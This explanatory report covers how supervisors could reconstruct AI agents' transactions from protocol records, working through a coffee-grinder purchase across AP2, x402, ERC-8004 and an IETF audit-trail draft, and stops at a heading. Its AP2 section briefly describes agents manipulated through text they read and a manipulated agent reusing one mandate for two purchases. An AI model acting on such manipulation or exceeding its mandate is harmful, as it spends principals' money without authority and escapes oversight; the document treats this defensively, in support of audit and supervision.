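# Building regulatory observability into the protocols that AI agents transact over

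## What regulatory observability means when AI agents transact

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as ordering or paying, on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Agents now find sellers, negotiate, pass parts of a job to other agents and pay. They do this over agent protocols, which are shared message formats and rules that agents, tools, merchants and payment firms use to deal with each other. A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether firms and markets follow the rules. Regulatory observability is the supervisor's ability to use the records a protocol produces to reconstruct what agents did, on what authority and with what result.

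In some places, AI agents already initiate large numbers of transactions. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned. Mastercard and Visa were still running pilots when the study appeared in July.

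### Who knows what about one purchase

A café owner who needs a coffee grinder authorises her agent to buy one for at most £600 within seven days. She does this with a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. The agent hands the price search to a sub-agent run by a different company, and the sub-agent pays 2p for a price feed. The owner's agent then agrees on £580 with a merchant's selling agent and pays over a payment rail, which could be a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. The delegation chain is the ordered list of who passed authority to whom, here from owner to agent to sub-agent.

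Nobody in this story sees all of it.

| Step | Who holds a record | Who would not normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner signs the mandate | The owner; the firm that runs her agent | The merchant, unless the protocol passes the mandate on |
| The agent hands over the price search | The two firms that run the agent and the sub-agent | The merchant; the payment firm; quite possibly the owner |
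| The sub-agent pays 2p for the feed | The sub-agent's operator; the feed's seller; whoever carries the 2p | The merchant; the owner's bank |
| The two agents agree on £580 | The agent's operator; the merchant | The payment firm, which gets little more than an amount and a payee |
| The £580 moves | The payment firms; the merchant; the owner | The sub-agent's operator; the feed's seller |
| The grinder arrives, or does not | The merchant; the courier; the owner | The agent's operator, unless someone reports back |

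A supervisor starts with none of these records. It can request them if it has the power to, but it first has to know whom to ask, and the bank statement the owner attaches to a complaint will not mention the sub-agent.

### What the term covers

The important verb in the definition is "reconstruct", because a supervisor will nearly always examine the grinder purchase after it happens, perhaps months later. An outsider then needs enough surviving evidence to piece together what happened, and needs to be able to trust that evidence. Engineers use "observability" in much the same sense, calling a system observable if its outputs are enough to work out what went on inside it.

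Firms also monitor their own agents, which is different from regulatory observability. The company that runs the café owner's agent may watch every step the agent takes, and it has good commercial reasons to. But it chooses which records to keep and for how long, and it stores them in its own format. It also sees only what passes through its own systems, so it can't tell whether the merchant's selling agent quoted £540 to the café next door.

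Observability requires giving the supervisor access to the records, but not publishing them where the owner's competitors could see them. Some proposals would extend visibility beyond supervisors. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) calls on governments to support standards under which agents output identifiers that indicate the accountable developer, and more generally to make information visible for third-party researchers to analyse.

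A control that blocks an action, such as the payment firm's £600 cap on each charge, protects the owner whether or not anyone looks at a record. The cap doesn't stop a wrong purchase that stays within the limit, such as a £580 grinder that the agent picked because the merchant pays the agent's operator a commission. And when a control fails, someone has to find out, which takes a record. The mandate can serve as a control when the payment firm checks the £580 charge against it before paying, and as evidence when a supervisor reads it six months later.

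### Case, firm and market

Supervisors ask questions at three levels, and records that are good enough for one level can be nearly useless at another.

At the case level, the question is about one transaction. Suppose the owner cancelled the mandate on the morning of the fifth day and the agent bought the grinder that afternoon. To determine whether the agent still had authority, a supervisor needs the mandate, the times of the cancellation and the order, and some evidence of when the cancellation reached the agent's operator. Mills describes the test as whether the action falls "within a valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority", which is harder to establish than whether the customer once clicked a button.

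At the firm level, regulators look for patterns in one company's conduct. Suppose one provider's agents keep choosing merchants that pay the provider a referral fee, and spend an average of £30 more than the cheapest suitable offer they found. The café owner's purchase looks normal on its own. The pattern appears only across thousands of purchases, and only if the records include the offers the agents turned down. Mills raises the same worry about consumer finance, where an AI interface might look like neutral help while its operator tunes it for engagement, conversion or revenue.

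The market level covers patterns across firms. Mills gives the example of a widely used model whose behaviour changes after an update. Each firm that relies on the model may notice only signals too weak to prompt action, and no single firm can see the whole pattern. In the grinder trade, an update might make the buying agents of thirty providers slightly readier to accept a first offer. Merchants' selling agents would adapt by opening higher, and prices would gradually rise without any firm breaking a rule. To catch this, a supervisor would need records from many firms, with "offer" and "acceptance" defined the same way, and some indication of which model each agent ran on.

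Resolving a single case takes detailed records, answering a question about a firm takes complete ones, and answering a question about the market takes comparable ones. The full log of the café owner's agent would probably be enough to settle her complaint, but a supervisor could learn almost nothing from it about prices across the market. A daily table of prices and model versions from every provider would let the supervisor compare those prices, but would be of little use in settling her complaint.

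### Where the idea comes from

Much of the groundwork comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom certain AI agents are used. Chan and his co-authors chose the term over "transparency" because they believed it was somewhat more common in regulation. They distinguished both from "explainability", which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. This distinction is useful for supervisors, who can establish that an agent spent £580 under a live mandate without knowing why the model chose that merchant.

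*Visibility into AI Agents* assesses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In a summary for the research organisation GovAI, its lead author, Chan, uses payments to illustrate several of them.

An agent identifier lets people and programs know when they are dealing with an agent. For example, when an agent transacts with a bank, the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its user) could send the bank the agent's unique ID, along with facts such as whether the agent has met certain security standards. Identifiers extend the idea of watermarking text and images to everything an agent outputs, including its requests to outside tools and services. Regulators could also use aggregated identifiers to measure how much agent activity there is in a sector.

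In real-time monitoring, people or software watch the agent as it acts and flag certain behaviour, such as payments above a set amount, for the user to review. Chan expects this to work best where the behaviour clearly breaks a policy, because someone has to judge the flag quickly. Watching a single system may miss feedback loops between groups of agents.

Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. The argument for them is that people may recognise harmful behaviour only long after it happened. A log of the agent's memory or reasoning might help explain a malfunction, and a log of its tool use might help identify effects on third parties. Combining the logs of several agents might reveal risks that arise from their interaction.

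Of these measures, identifiers and logs contribute most to regulatory observability. Monitoring would catch a £640 order before it goes through, so it is closer to a firm's own controls.

Chan builds the scheme around deployers because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. But people can also run agents themselves, on their own hardware or rented cloud machines, and then no deployer keeps the log. Chan accepts that visibility is much harder to get in that case and suggests that outside service providers could set their own conditions. A bank, for example, could require a digital signature that uniquely identifies the agent. The summary also warns that information about agents reveals a good deal about their users, that whoever collects it could abuse it, and that it reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

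The later *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more hopeful about what can be recorded. It points out that developers can design AI agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which nobody can do with a human agent, and argues that AI agents' actions may therefore be more legible than those of human agents. It still finds visibility limited, partly because AI agents operate at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't handle.

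*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) brought these ideas to a financial regulator, the FCA. The FCA's Board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and published seven non-binding recommendations on 6 July 2026. The FCA's Board and executive decide what to do with them.

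One recommendation is that the FCA should consider enabling the foundations for "agentic finance". The term covers payments by agents and also wider tasks such as switching insurers or managing savings. Mills names six building blocks for it:

- Data. An agent needs goal data (what the principal wants), observation data (prices, terms, who the counterparty is) and outcome data (what actually happened). Mills singles out outcome data as important for supervision and redress.
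- Identity. A firm has to be able to link an agent to a customer and a mandate. The UK does not define agent identity and has no registry of agent operators, so a firm that receives an agent's request cannot tell the agent from an impersonator.
- Authorisation and delegation. Principals need to grant bounded, revocable authority that lasts for days or weeks. Open banking, the British system for sharing bank data with a customer's permission, still expects a human to click "approve".
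- Execution, meaning payment. The existing payment rules assume a human approver as well.
- Liability. A firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss will probably insist on human confirmation at every step, and much of the point of delegating then disappears.
- Supervision and audit at scale.

The core of the definition used here comes from Mills's two sentences on that last block, in the annex on infrastructure. Regulators and consumers both need to understand what an agent did, on what authority and with what result. This understanding can resolve an individual's complaint and, in aggregate, gives the FCA a way to detect systemic patterns. Individual complaints belong to the case level and systemic patterns mostly to the market level. Between them is the firm level, where ordinary supervision takes place, and Mills calls firm-by-firm supervision the foundation of the regulatory model. A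 separate recommendation covers the AI tools the FCA would use to look for systemic patterns.

The annex does not itemise what a record should contain. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard does, in its summary of the Review, where it infers that firms will need end-to-end audit systems that can record:

- who the customer is
- which agent acted
- the mandate that applied when it acted
- the data it used
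- the instruction it was following, or the reasoning that led it there
- what it did
- what came of it
- whether anyone later challenged or escalated the matter

For the grinder, most of this is easy to picture, but the data relied on and the reasoning path are awkward. The sub-agent's operator and the seller of the price feed hold some of the data, and neither has any relationship with the café owner. The reasoning path, if it exists at all, is in the systems of whoever runs the agent or its model.

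### Protocol or record-keeping

The list leaves open whether the protocol should produce the records as a by-product of every transaction or each firm should keep its own and hand them over on request.

Leaving it to firms fits how supervision already works. Firms answer for the services they provide, including those that depend on someone else's model. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), another law firm's briefing, stresses that the Review recommends no AI-specific regulation, and reads it as suggesting that firms will be expected to keep robust records that let them trace how AI-assisted decisions were made. A firm's own logs are also likely to be the most detailed. Protocol messages contain only what one party sends to another, so they may never include the offers the café owner's agent rejected or its reasons. Sensitive details stay with the firm until someone has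 grounds to ask for them. A firm can also change its logs when its systems change, without waiting for a committee to revise a common standard.

The case for building observability into the protocol is that firms' separate records may not connect. At least five organisations take part in the grinder purchase, and a financial supervisor may have no authority over several of them. If each keeps flawless logs but uses its own reference numbers, nothing links the 2p payment to the £580 one. Mills expects that if platforms and payment schemes keep setting separate standards for agent identity, regulators will see only what those platforms and schemes "voluntarily disclose" about agents' activity. Mills also judges that the general-purpose protocols now in use lack strong audit standards because they developed outside regulated finance.

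The case for common records gets stronger as regulators' questions get broader. A complaint names at least one firm, and a patient investigator can follow the delegation chain from there if everyone along it kept records. But nobody can send information requests about a market-wide pattern that nobody yet suspects. Even common records capture only what passes through the protocol, and their quality depends on what the parties put in. Mills makes a related point about commercial standards for data access, which a bank could technically comply with while exposing as little as possible.

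Mills sees room for both approaches. For record-keeping, Mills asks the FCA to consider defining how firms should evidence what their agents did. For common rules, the Review sets out four routes. The FCA could develop a trusted agent protocol that firms would have to follow. It could write agent standards into Open Finance, the planned extension of data sharing from bank accounts to savings, investments, pensions and insurance. It could also work through international standard-setters, or join other British regulators in a protocol for the whole economy. Mills recommends the Open Finance route, but concedes that it may mature more slowly than AI adoption, and considers a dedicated protocol the other viable choice, either in sequence or in parallel. The economy-wide protocol would suit the café owner best, because a coffee grinder is not a financial product, but Mills thinks it might exceed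 the FCA's powers or capacity.

Firms could keep the detailed logs while the protocol carries a few shared facts, such as the agent's identity, a reference to the mandate and a trace identifier (a label that stays with the transaction through every step so that separate records can be joined). The disagreement would then be narrower and more technical, about how few facts the protocol can carry before the market-level questions become impossible to answer.

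## What today's agent protocols already record

The grinder purchase would pass through several protocols, because separate ones handle calling a tool, talking to another agent, checking out, proving authority and moving money. Their designers mostly had buyers, sellers and payment firms in mind. But some of these protocols already produce signed records that a supervisor could use, while others record little more than an amount and two addresses.

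### The layers

| Protocol | What it standardises | Who is behind it | Possible part in the grinder purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent connects to tools and data sources | Anthropic created it; the Linux Foundation now hosts it | The sub-agent looks up a price list |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other, exchange messages and track tasks | Google created it; the Linux Foundation now hosts it | The owner's agent hands over the price search |
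| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout between an agent and a merchant | OpenAI and Stripe | The agent builds the order and gets a total |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that an agent has authority to pay | Google created it; the FIDO Alliance now develops it | The agent shows that it may spend £580 |
| x402 | Small payments inside a web request, usually in digital dollars | Coinbase | The sub-agent pays 2p for the feed |
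| Machine Payments Protocol | Payments between machines | Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain | An alternative route for the 2p |
| Mastercard's and Visa's agent schemes | Card payments that an agent starts | The card networks | An alternative route for the £580 |

MCP (current revision 28 July 2026) and A2A carry the messages around a purchase. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both protocols define how parties communicate but leave the application to decide whether to trust the other side. A message between two agents might include "£580" or "for a café", but neither protocol has a standard field for a price or a mandate. AP2, which is available as an extension to A2A, adds both fields.

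*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also describes a legal gap. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. The paper argues for a legal registry that Blycha and colleagues designed, but the gap exists regardless of the registry's merits.

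The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol are competing standards for checkout. Merchants use the Universal Commerce Protocol to sell through Google's AI products, and AP2 plugs into it. The card networks plan to build on their existing authentication and security standards, according to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a briefing by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick.

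Some abbreviations have two meanings, which can mislead readers of the specifications. "MPP" can mean the Machine Payments Protocol, but in AP2's documents it means a merchant payment processor. "ACP" can mean the Agentic Commerce Protocol or the unrelated Agent Commerce Protocol from the blockchain project Virtuals.

### The £580 purchase through AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The current version is 0.2. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes separate mandates for the purchase and the payment. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may spend, and the payment firms check it.

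Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum of £600, for a purchase that nobody has found yet. A closed mandate authorises one finished order. If the café owner were at her screen when the agent was ready to buy, she could approve the closed mandates herself. She wants the agent to buy in her absence, so the purchase runs like this:

1. Her agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The checkout mandate lists acceptable grinders by product identifier and can also list acceptable merchants. The payment mandate sets the £600 maximum and includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and both expire after seven days.
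2. A "trusted surface" shows her the drafts. This is an approval screen that has to run on ordinary, predictable code with no AI model involved. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
3. She gets on with her day. The agent settles on a merchant and a price, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout that lists the grinder and the £580.
4. The agent creates the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The closed checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout. The closed payment mandate gives the payee, the amount and the card. A hash of the merchant's checkout appears in both, which ties the payment to the goods.
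5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that holds the owner's card details, such as a digital wallet. The credential provider checks that £580 is within the limit and returns a payment token. It may also share the mandate with the card network.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks them against the current order and the owner's limits.
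7. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandate and processes the payment. It then sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout receipt.

| Item | Who signs it | Who checks it | Who may be able to produce it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The trusted surface | The merchant | The agent's operator; the merchant |
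| Open payment mandate | The trusted surface | The credential provider; the network; the payment processor | The agent's operator; the credential provider; the network; the payment processor |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent, around a checkout the merchant has signed | The merchant | The agent's operator; the merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The credential provider; the network; the payment processor | The agent's operator; the credential provider; the network; the payment processor |
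| Checkout receipt | The merchant | Whoever examines a dispute | The agent's operator; the merchant |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor, or the credential provider if it refuses | Whoever examines a dispute | The agent's operator; the credential provider; the network; the payment processor |

This is good evidence, and it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop an attacker from manipulating an AI model through the text it reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to check what it does. Failed attempts are recorded too. If the agent had tried to spend £640, the credential provider would have had to return a receipt with an error code.

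The last column of the table is weaker than it looks because AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves retention and retrieval out of scope. The credential provider has to store the payment receipt, and the agent stores each mandate with its receipt, but the specification sets no minimum period. It suggests that an automated way to request a checkout mandate, using the identifier in the payment mandate, would be very useful, but doesn't include one.

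The evidence that the owner agreed also depends on whose key the trusted surface uses. The owner might hold a digital credential from an issuer the merchant trusts, perhaps her bank, and sign with her own key. Or the company that runs her agent might sign with its own key, and the merchant trusts the company to have asked her. A supervisor investigating that company would then have only the company's signature as evidence that she agreed.

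AP2 also does not settle whether the mandate was still live. Suppose again that the owner cancels on the morning of the fifth day. The shopping agent should give her a way to manage active mandates, but version 0.2 defines no message for passing a cancellation on to the merchant or the credential provider. They would see genuine signatures on a mandate with two days left to run. A mandate's start and expiry times are optional fields in any case, although the specification recommends a short expiry and requires a timestamp on every receipt.

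The goods raise a similar problem. AP2's standard constraint on goods is a list of product identifiers, so someone has to turn "a coffee grinder" into specific models before the owner signs. A merchant that isn't sure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm. But constraints are optional, and a mandate without the list would contain a price limit and no description of what she asked for.

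AP2 does not cover the sub-agent. According to the specification, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but this is outside its current scope. The owner's signature therefore covers only her own agent. Mandates also omit the price search, the negotiation and the offers her agent turned down, all of which come before the merchant creates the checkout.

Some failures would show up only when someone compared records from several firms. A manipulated agent could use one open mandate to buy a grinder from each of two merchants. AP2 forbids the agent from trying a second purchase unless the first merchant has rejected the first one, but each merchant would see a valid mandate. The credential provider is better placed to notice because both requests go through it. The specification allows but does not require it to reject overlapping mandates.

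### What the bank sees

Most card payments today come with none of these mandates. In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the problem is that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

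For the grinder, the bank would see £580, the merchant's name and the date. If the owner complained that she had set a £500 limit, the bank would have nothing to check her claim against.

AP2 would close only part of this gap. The credential provider sees the £600 limit, but the bank that issued the card sees it only if someone forwards the payment mandate. That mandate refers to the goods only through a hash, because AP2 is designed to keep shopping details from payment firms. With the mandate, the bank could confirm that £580 was within the limit, but not whether the owner had asked for a grinder or a dishwasher. To find out, it would need the checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent's operator.

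It is also unclear how much weight courts and regulators will give the mandates. Klungness and colleagues write that this kind of authorisation trail is still untested before either.

### The 2p payment through x402

Card networks are a poor fit for a 2p payment. Stripe's standard online rate in the US is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fixed fee alone would be more than ten times the price of the feed. x402 avoids the card network by putting the payment inside the web request.

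The sub-agent asks the feed's server for the data. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment requirements. The sub-agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached. A third party called a facilitator verifies the payment and submits it to a blockchain, usually as a transfer of USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. The sub-agent then receives the price data.

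On the public blockchain, anyone can see:

- the payer's wallet address
- the recipient's wallet address
- the amount
- the time
- a one-time number that stops anyone from using the same authorisation twice

A supervisor can read all of this without legal powers, and neither the sub-agent's operator nor the feed's seller can quietly delete it afterwards.

However, the blockchain doesn't record the web request or describe what the sub-agent bought. It also doesn't show whether the data arrived, who owns either wallet, or that the purchase was for a café owner whose agent was about to spend £580. Nor does it show that this was an x402 payment because, as Xiong and colleagues explain, the payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorisation.

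This makes it hard to measure how much people use x402. Xiong and colleagues count every transfer of the right form and treat the result as an upper bound. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test. It starts from a public index of 21 facilitators, looks for transactions sent from their addresses or handled by their contracts, and then matches the payer, recipient and amount. This may miss facilitators that aren't in the index.

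Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments made over 30 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. The payments totalled $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average buyer made nearly 700 payments. The 2p feed would be a typical purchase. The buyer and seller figures count wallets, though, and a script with no AI model can pay over x402 as easily as an agent can.

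Even linking a payment to a known agent is difficult. When several agents share a wallet, a transfer to it doesn't show which of them got the money. Other payments go through an escrow contract that holds the money until the job is done. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 payments that reviewers had cited as proof of dealing with an agent, and 668 of them led to the same contract, which handles every job on Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. The deposit has no job number, and the contract later pays an address that doesn't match any wallet the agents have declared. In their assessment, a payment can be cleanly linked to an agent only if it goes directly to a wallet that exactly one agent has declared as its own at that moment.

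AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that combines it with x402, so the sub-agent could have its own mandate for buying data. But that mandate would come from whoever instructed the sub-agent, and AP2 still wouldn't connect it to the café owner's mandate.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

A public register of agents might at least put names to anonymous wallets. ERC-8004, the main attempt at one, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and has since spread to other blockchains. Its identity registry gives each agent a number, held as a token that the owner can sell or transfer, and a link to a file describing what the agent does. A reputation registry holds feedback from clients. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet live on the chains that Xiong and colleagues studied when they finished collecting data in May.

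Anyone can register an agent without permission, and registrations have grown quickly. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Two studies have examined what such registrations represent.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, including 173,473 registrations. They then tried to fetch each agent's description file.

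| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Roughly 7% of all registrations therefore had a valid file that offered a service. The reasons differ by chain. On Ethereum, 48% of agents came from bulk transactions, many of which created placeholders that nobody filled in. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had valid files, but few listed a service, and much of the text was boilerplate.

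A developer might reserve an identity before building the agent, so a placeholder isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. Platforms also register agents for other people. One account on Base, which the study associates with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. The owner of the wallet that first registered an agent may therefore have no role in running it.

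In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) checked the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum for several kinds of evidence that each was in use, with data up to 9 April. Only 67 listed a service and 628 had any feedback. Just 19 had a description, a service, feedback and a registration on another blockchain. Ten wallets owned 51% of the agents.

These results are bleaker than those of Xiong and colleagues, probably in part because of the sample. More than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum on launch day, so the first 10,000 probably all date from the initial rush. Both studies cover the first months of registration on Ethereum, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Neither shows that agents in general are inactive, because an agent can do plenty of business without registering. The owner's agent, for example, could buy the grinder through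 AP2 without an ERC-8004 number.

The feedback is even less reliable. ERC-8004 lets clients attach proof of payment to a review but doesn't require it. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each chain had no payment or task attached. They also looked for groups of reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source, which suggests that one person controls them. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source of funds doesn't prove common control, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But posting a review on Base typically costs about a quarter of a US cent, and one review is usually enough to lift an agent's average score above 90 out of 100.

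A supervisor can use the registry as a list of claims to check. A wallet address from the 2p payment might lead to an agent number, and the agent number to a working website and a company. For most entries, the search would currently end at the agent number.

### What the records contain

The table below shows whether the records that AP2, x402 and ERC-8004 produce contain each of eight fields. The AP2 column assumes that the owner is absent when the agent buys. The x402 column covers only what reaches the blockchain.

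| Field | AP2 mandates and receipts | x402 payment | ERC-8004 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Absent by name; the card or other payment method is required | Absent | Absent |
| Agent | Required, as a public key; its operator and model are absent | Absent; the payer's wallet address is required | Required, as a registry number |
| Mandate in force | Required; start and expiry times are optional | Absent | Absent |
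| Delegation | Required from owner to agent; absent from agent to sub-agent | Absent | Absent |
| Counterparty | Required, with a name | Required, as a wallet address | Required, as the reviewer's wallet address |
| Price | Required | Required | Absent; proof of payment is optional |
| Reason for the choice | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Outcome | Required for the order and payment; absent for delivery | Required for the transfer; absent for delivery | Required, as a score with no fixed scale |

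Today's agent protocols reliably record the price and the counterparty, because no payment can happen without them. None records the reason for the agent's choice, which is understandable because a merchant can sell a grinder without knowing why the agent picked it.

The gap in the "agent" row is easier to overlook. AP2 identifies an agent by a cryptographic key and leaves any further identification to the checkout protocol. Two purchases with the same key came from the same agent, or at least from someone who controlled that key. But the key doesn't show which company ran the agent or which AI model it used, and a company could give each of its agents a different key.

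### Which questions these records can answer

AP2 comes closest to meeting a supervisor's needs in individual cases. If the firms involved have kept the mandates and receipts, a supervisor could confirm that the agent bought one of the listed grinders from an acceptable merchant for less than £600. If the owner says she never authorised the purchase, the supervisor could examine the signature. If she says that she cancelled, or that the grinder never arrived, the supervisor would need evidence from elsewhere. And if the agent overpaid because the sub-agent relied on a bad price feed, AP2's records would not show the mistake. The blockchain would show the 2p payment, but nothing would link it to the £580 purchase.

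When an agent pays by card without AP2, the supervisor, much like the bank, could see what the agent spent but would have to ask the agent's operator what the owner had authorised.

Today's records contain little information at the firm level. In the case of the provider whose agents favour merchants that pay it a referral fee, a supervisor could request a few months of closed mandates and work out which merchants the provider's customers bought from and at what price. It could check a sample against the merchants' copies to see whether the provider had left out any mandates. But the mandates would not include the referral fee or the cheaper grinders that the agents passed over.

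At the market level, the public blockchain gives everyone at once a nearly complete list of payments, which supervisors rarely get. Researchers without special access measured the volume, value and number of wallets in a month of x402 activity on Base. A sudden jump in the price of data feeds would be hard to spot, however, because the chain doesn't show which payments were for data feeds.

AP2's records, by contrast, contain the prices and products, but they are spread across every merchant, wallet and agent operator that uses the protocol, and nobody is responsible for collecting them. If a model update pushed up grinder prices, a supervisor that gathered all the mandates would see the rise but couldn't trace it to the update, because no field records which model an agent ran on.

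It would also need to make sure the figures were comparable. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of pence or cents, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. If some firms followed the definition and others copied the example, some spending limits in the pooled data would be a hundred times too low. A similar problem already exists on a larger scale in ERC-8004, where reviewers have used the same label for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. Even counts of registered agents differ. Xiong and colleagues found 50,985 on Base in May using the blockchain's own events, while Jin and colleagues found 40,591 there in August using a public registry interface.

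## Linking the records of one transaction across agents and firms

The 2p payment for the price feed and the £580 payment for the grinder belong to the same job, but nothing in today's protocols connects them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party record what it did and that all parties put the same label on their records, so that the records can be linked.

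Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, came out in May 2026 and would have lapsed on 19 November. In July the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session to form a working group, but a new version replaced the first on 7 September and runs until 11 March 2027.

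In one example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake. The design is meant to help trace such errors afterwards, and blocking bad actions in real time is out of scope.

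### Separate records under one label

Companies already have tools that record parts of a transaction. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists system logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks, but argues that they lack a common way to connect what a user wanted with who delegated authority and what happened as a result.

Under the proposal, the user's side records instructions and approvals, agents record their actions and delegations, and services such as the merchant and the feed's seller record what they received and did. The services' records are especially useful because they show each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent later reports.

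Kühlewind and Birkholz define four types of record:

- An interaction record covers what passes between a person and an agent, such as a prompt, an approval or a refusal. It can also cover a conversation between agents.
- An action record covers something an agent did to an outside system, captured at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, for what and within what limits.
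- An authorisation transition record covers a change in what an agent may do, such as a first grant, an extra approval, a cancellation or an expiry.

Every request carries an "audit context" that links its record to the others. The context includes a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which points to the record of whatever led to this step. It also names the party that is acting and the party it acts for. The context could travel in HTTP headers, which are labelled lines that accompany a web request, or in an access token, which is a signed credential that a server checks before giving software access. An auditor can match up the records later because every party used the same identifiers, so no central body has to do it.

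The context also contains the delegation chain as a plain list of owner, agent and sub-agent. Each party may add to the list, but nobody may remove or reorder earlier names. The list is easy to copy and search but also easy to fake, so the access token holds a cryptographic version that the merchant or an auditor can check. Nobody has yet specified how to reconcile the two when they disagree.

### The grinder purchase in four records

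Suppose the owner's agent lets the sub-agent search for prices and spend up to 10p on data, until the end of the second day. The table below shows what the main records might look like, in ordinary words because the draft's field names are placeholders.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Interaction | Delegation | Action | Action |
| Record identifier | int-1 | del-1 | act-1 | act-2 |
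| Trace identifier | grinder-7f3 | grinder-7f3 | grinder-7f3 | grinder-7f3 |
| Parent | None | int-1 | del-1 | int-1 |
| Time | Day 1, 09:00 | Day 2, 10:00 | Day 2, 10:01 | Day 5, 15:10 |
| Who acted | Owner | Agent | Sub-agent | Agent |
| What happened | Approved the purchase of a grinder | Handed over the price search | Bought a price feed for 2p | Bought a grinder for £580 |
| Delegation chain | Owner | Owner, agent, sub-agent | Owner, agent, sub-agent | Owner, agent |
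| Limits | £600; ends on day 7 | Price search; 10p for data; ends on day 2 | Price search; 10p for data; ends on day 2 | £600; ends on day 7 |
| Who makes the record | The owner's approval screen | The recorder for her agent | The feed's seller | The merchant |

An auditor who starts with the £580 order can search for "grinder-7f3" and find the 2p payment. The auditor can then use the parent row to trace the payment from the seller's record to the delegation, and from there to the owner's approval.

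A full set of records would include others, such as the authorisation transition record produced when the owner's approval gives the agent new authority. The parties would also have to agree on extra fields, because the draft's sample action record has no field for a price.

The 2p payment is harder to link because the draft builds on OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens, and plenty of software gets access in other ways. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step relies on cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. An x402 payment is similar, because the sub-agent gets the feed by signing a payment from its wallet. The sub-agent could still put the trace identifier in a header of its web request. If the seller's record also included the payment's one-time number, which appears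 on the blockchain, an auditor could match the record to the transfer.

### How an auditor finds a breach

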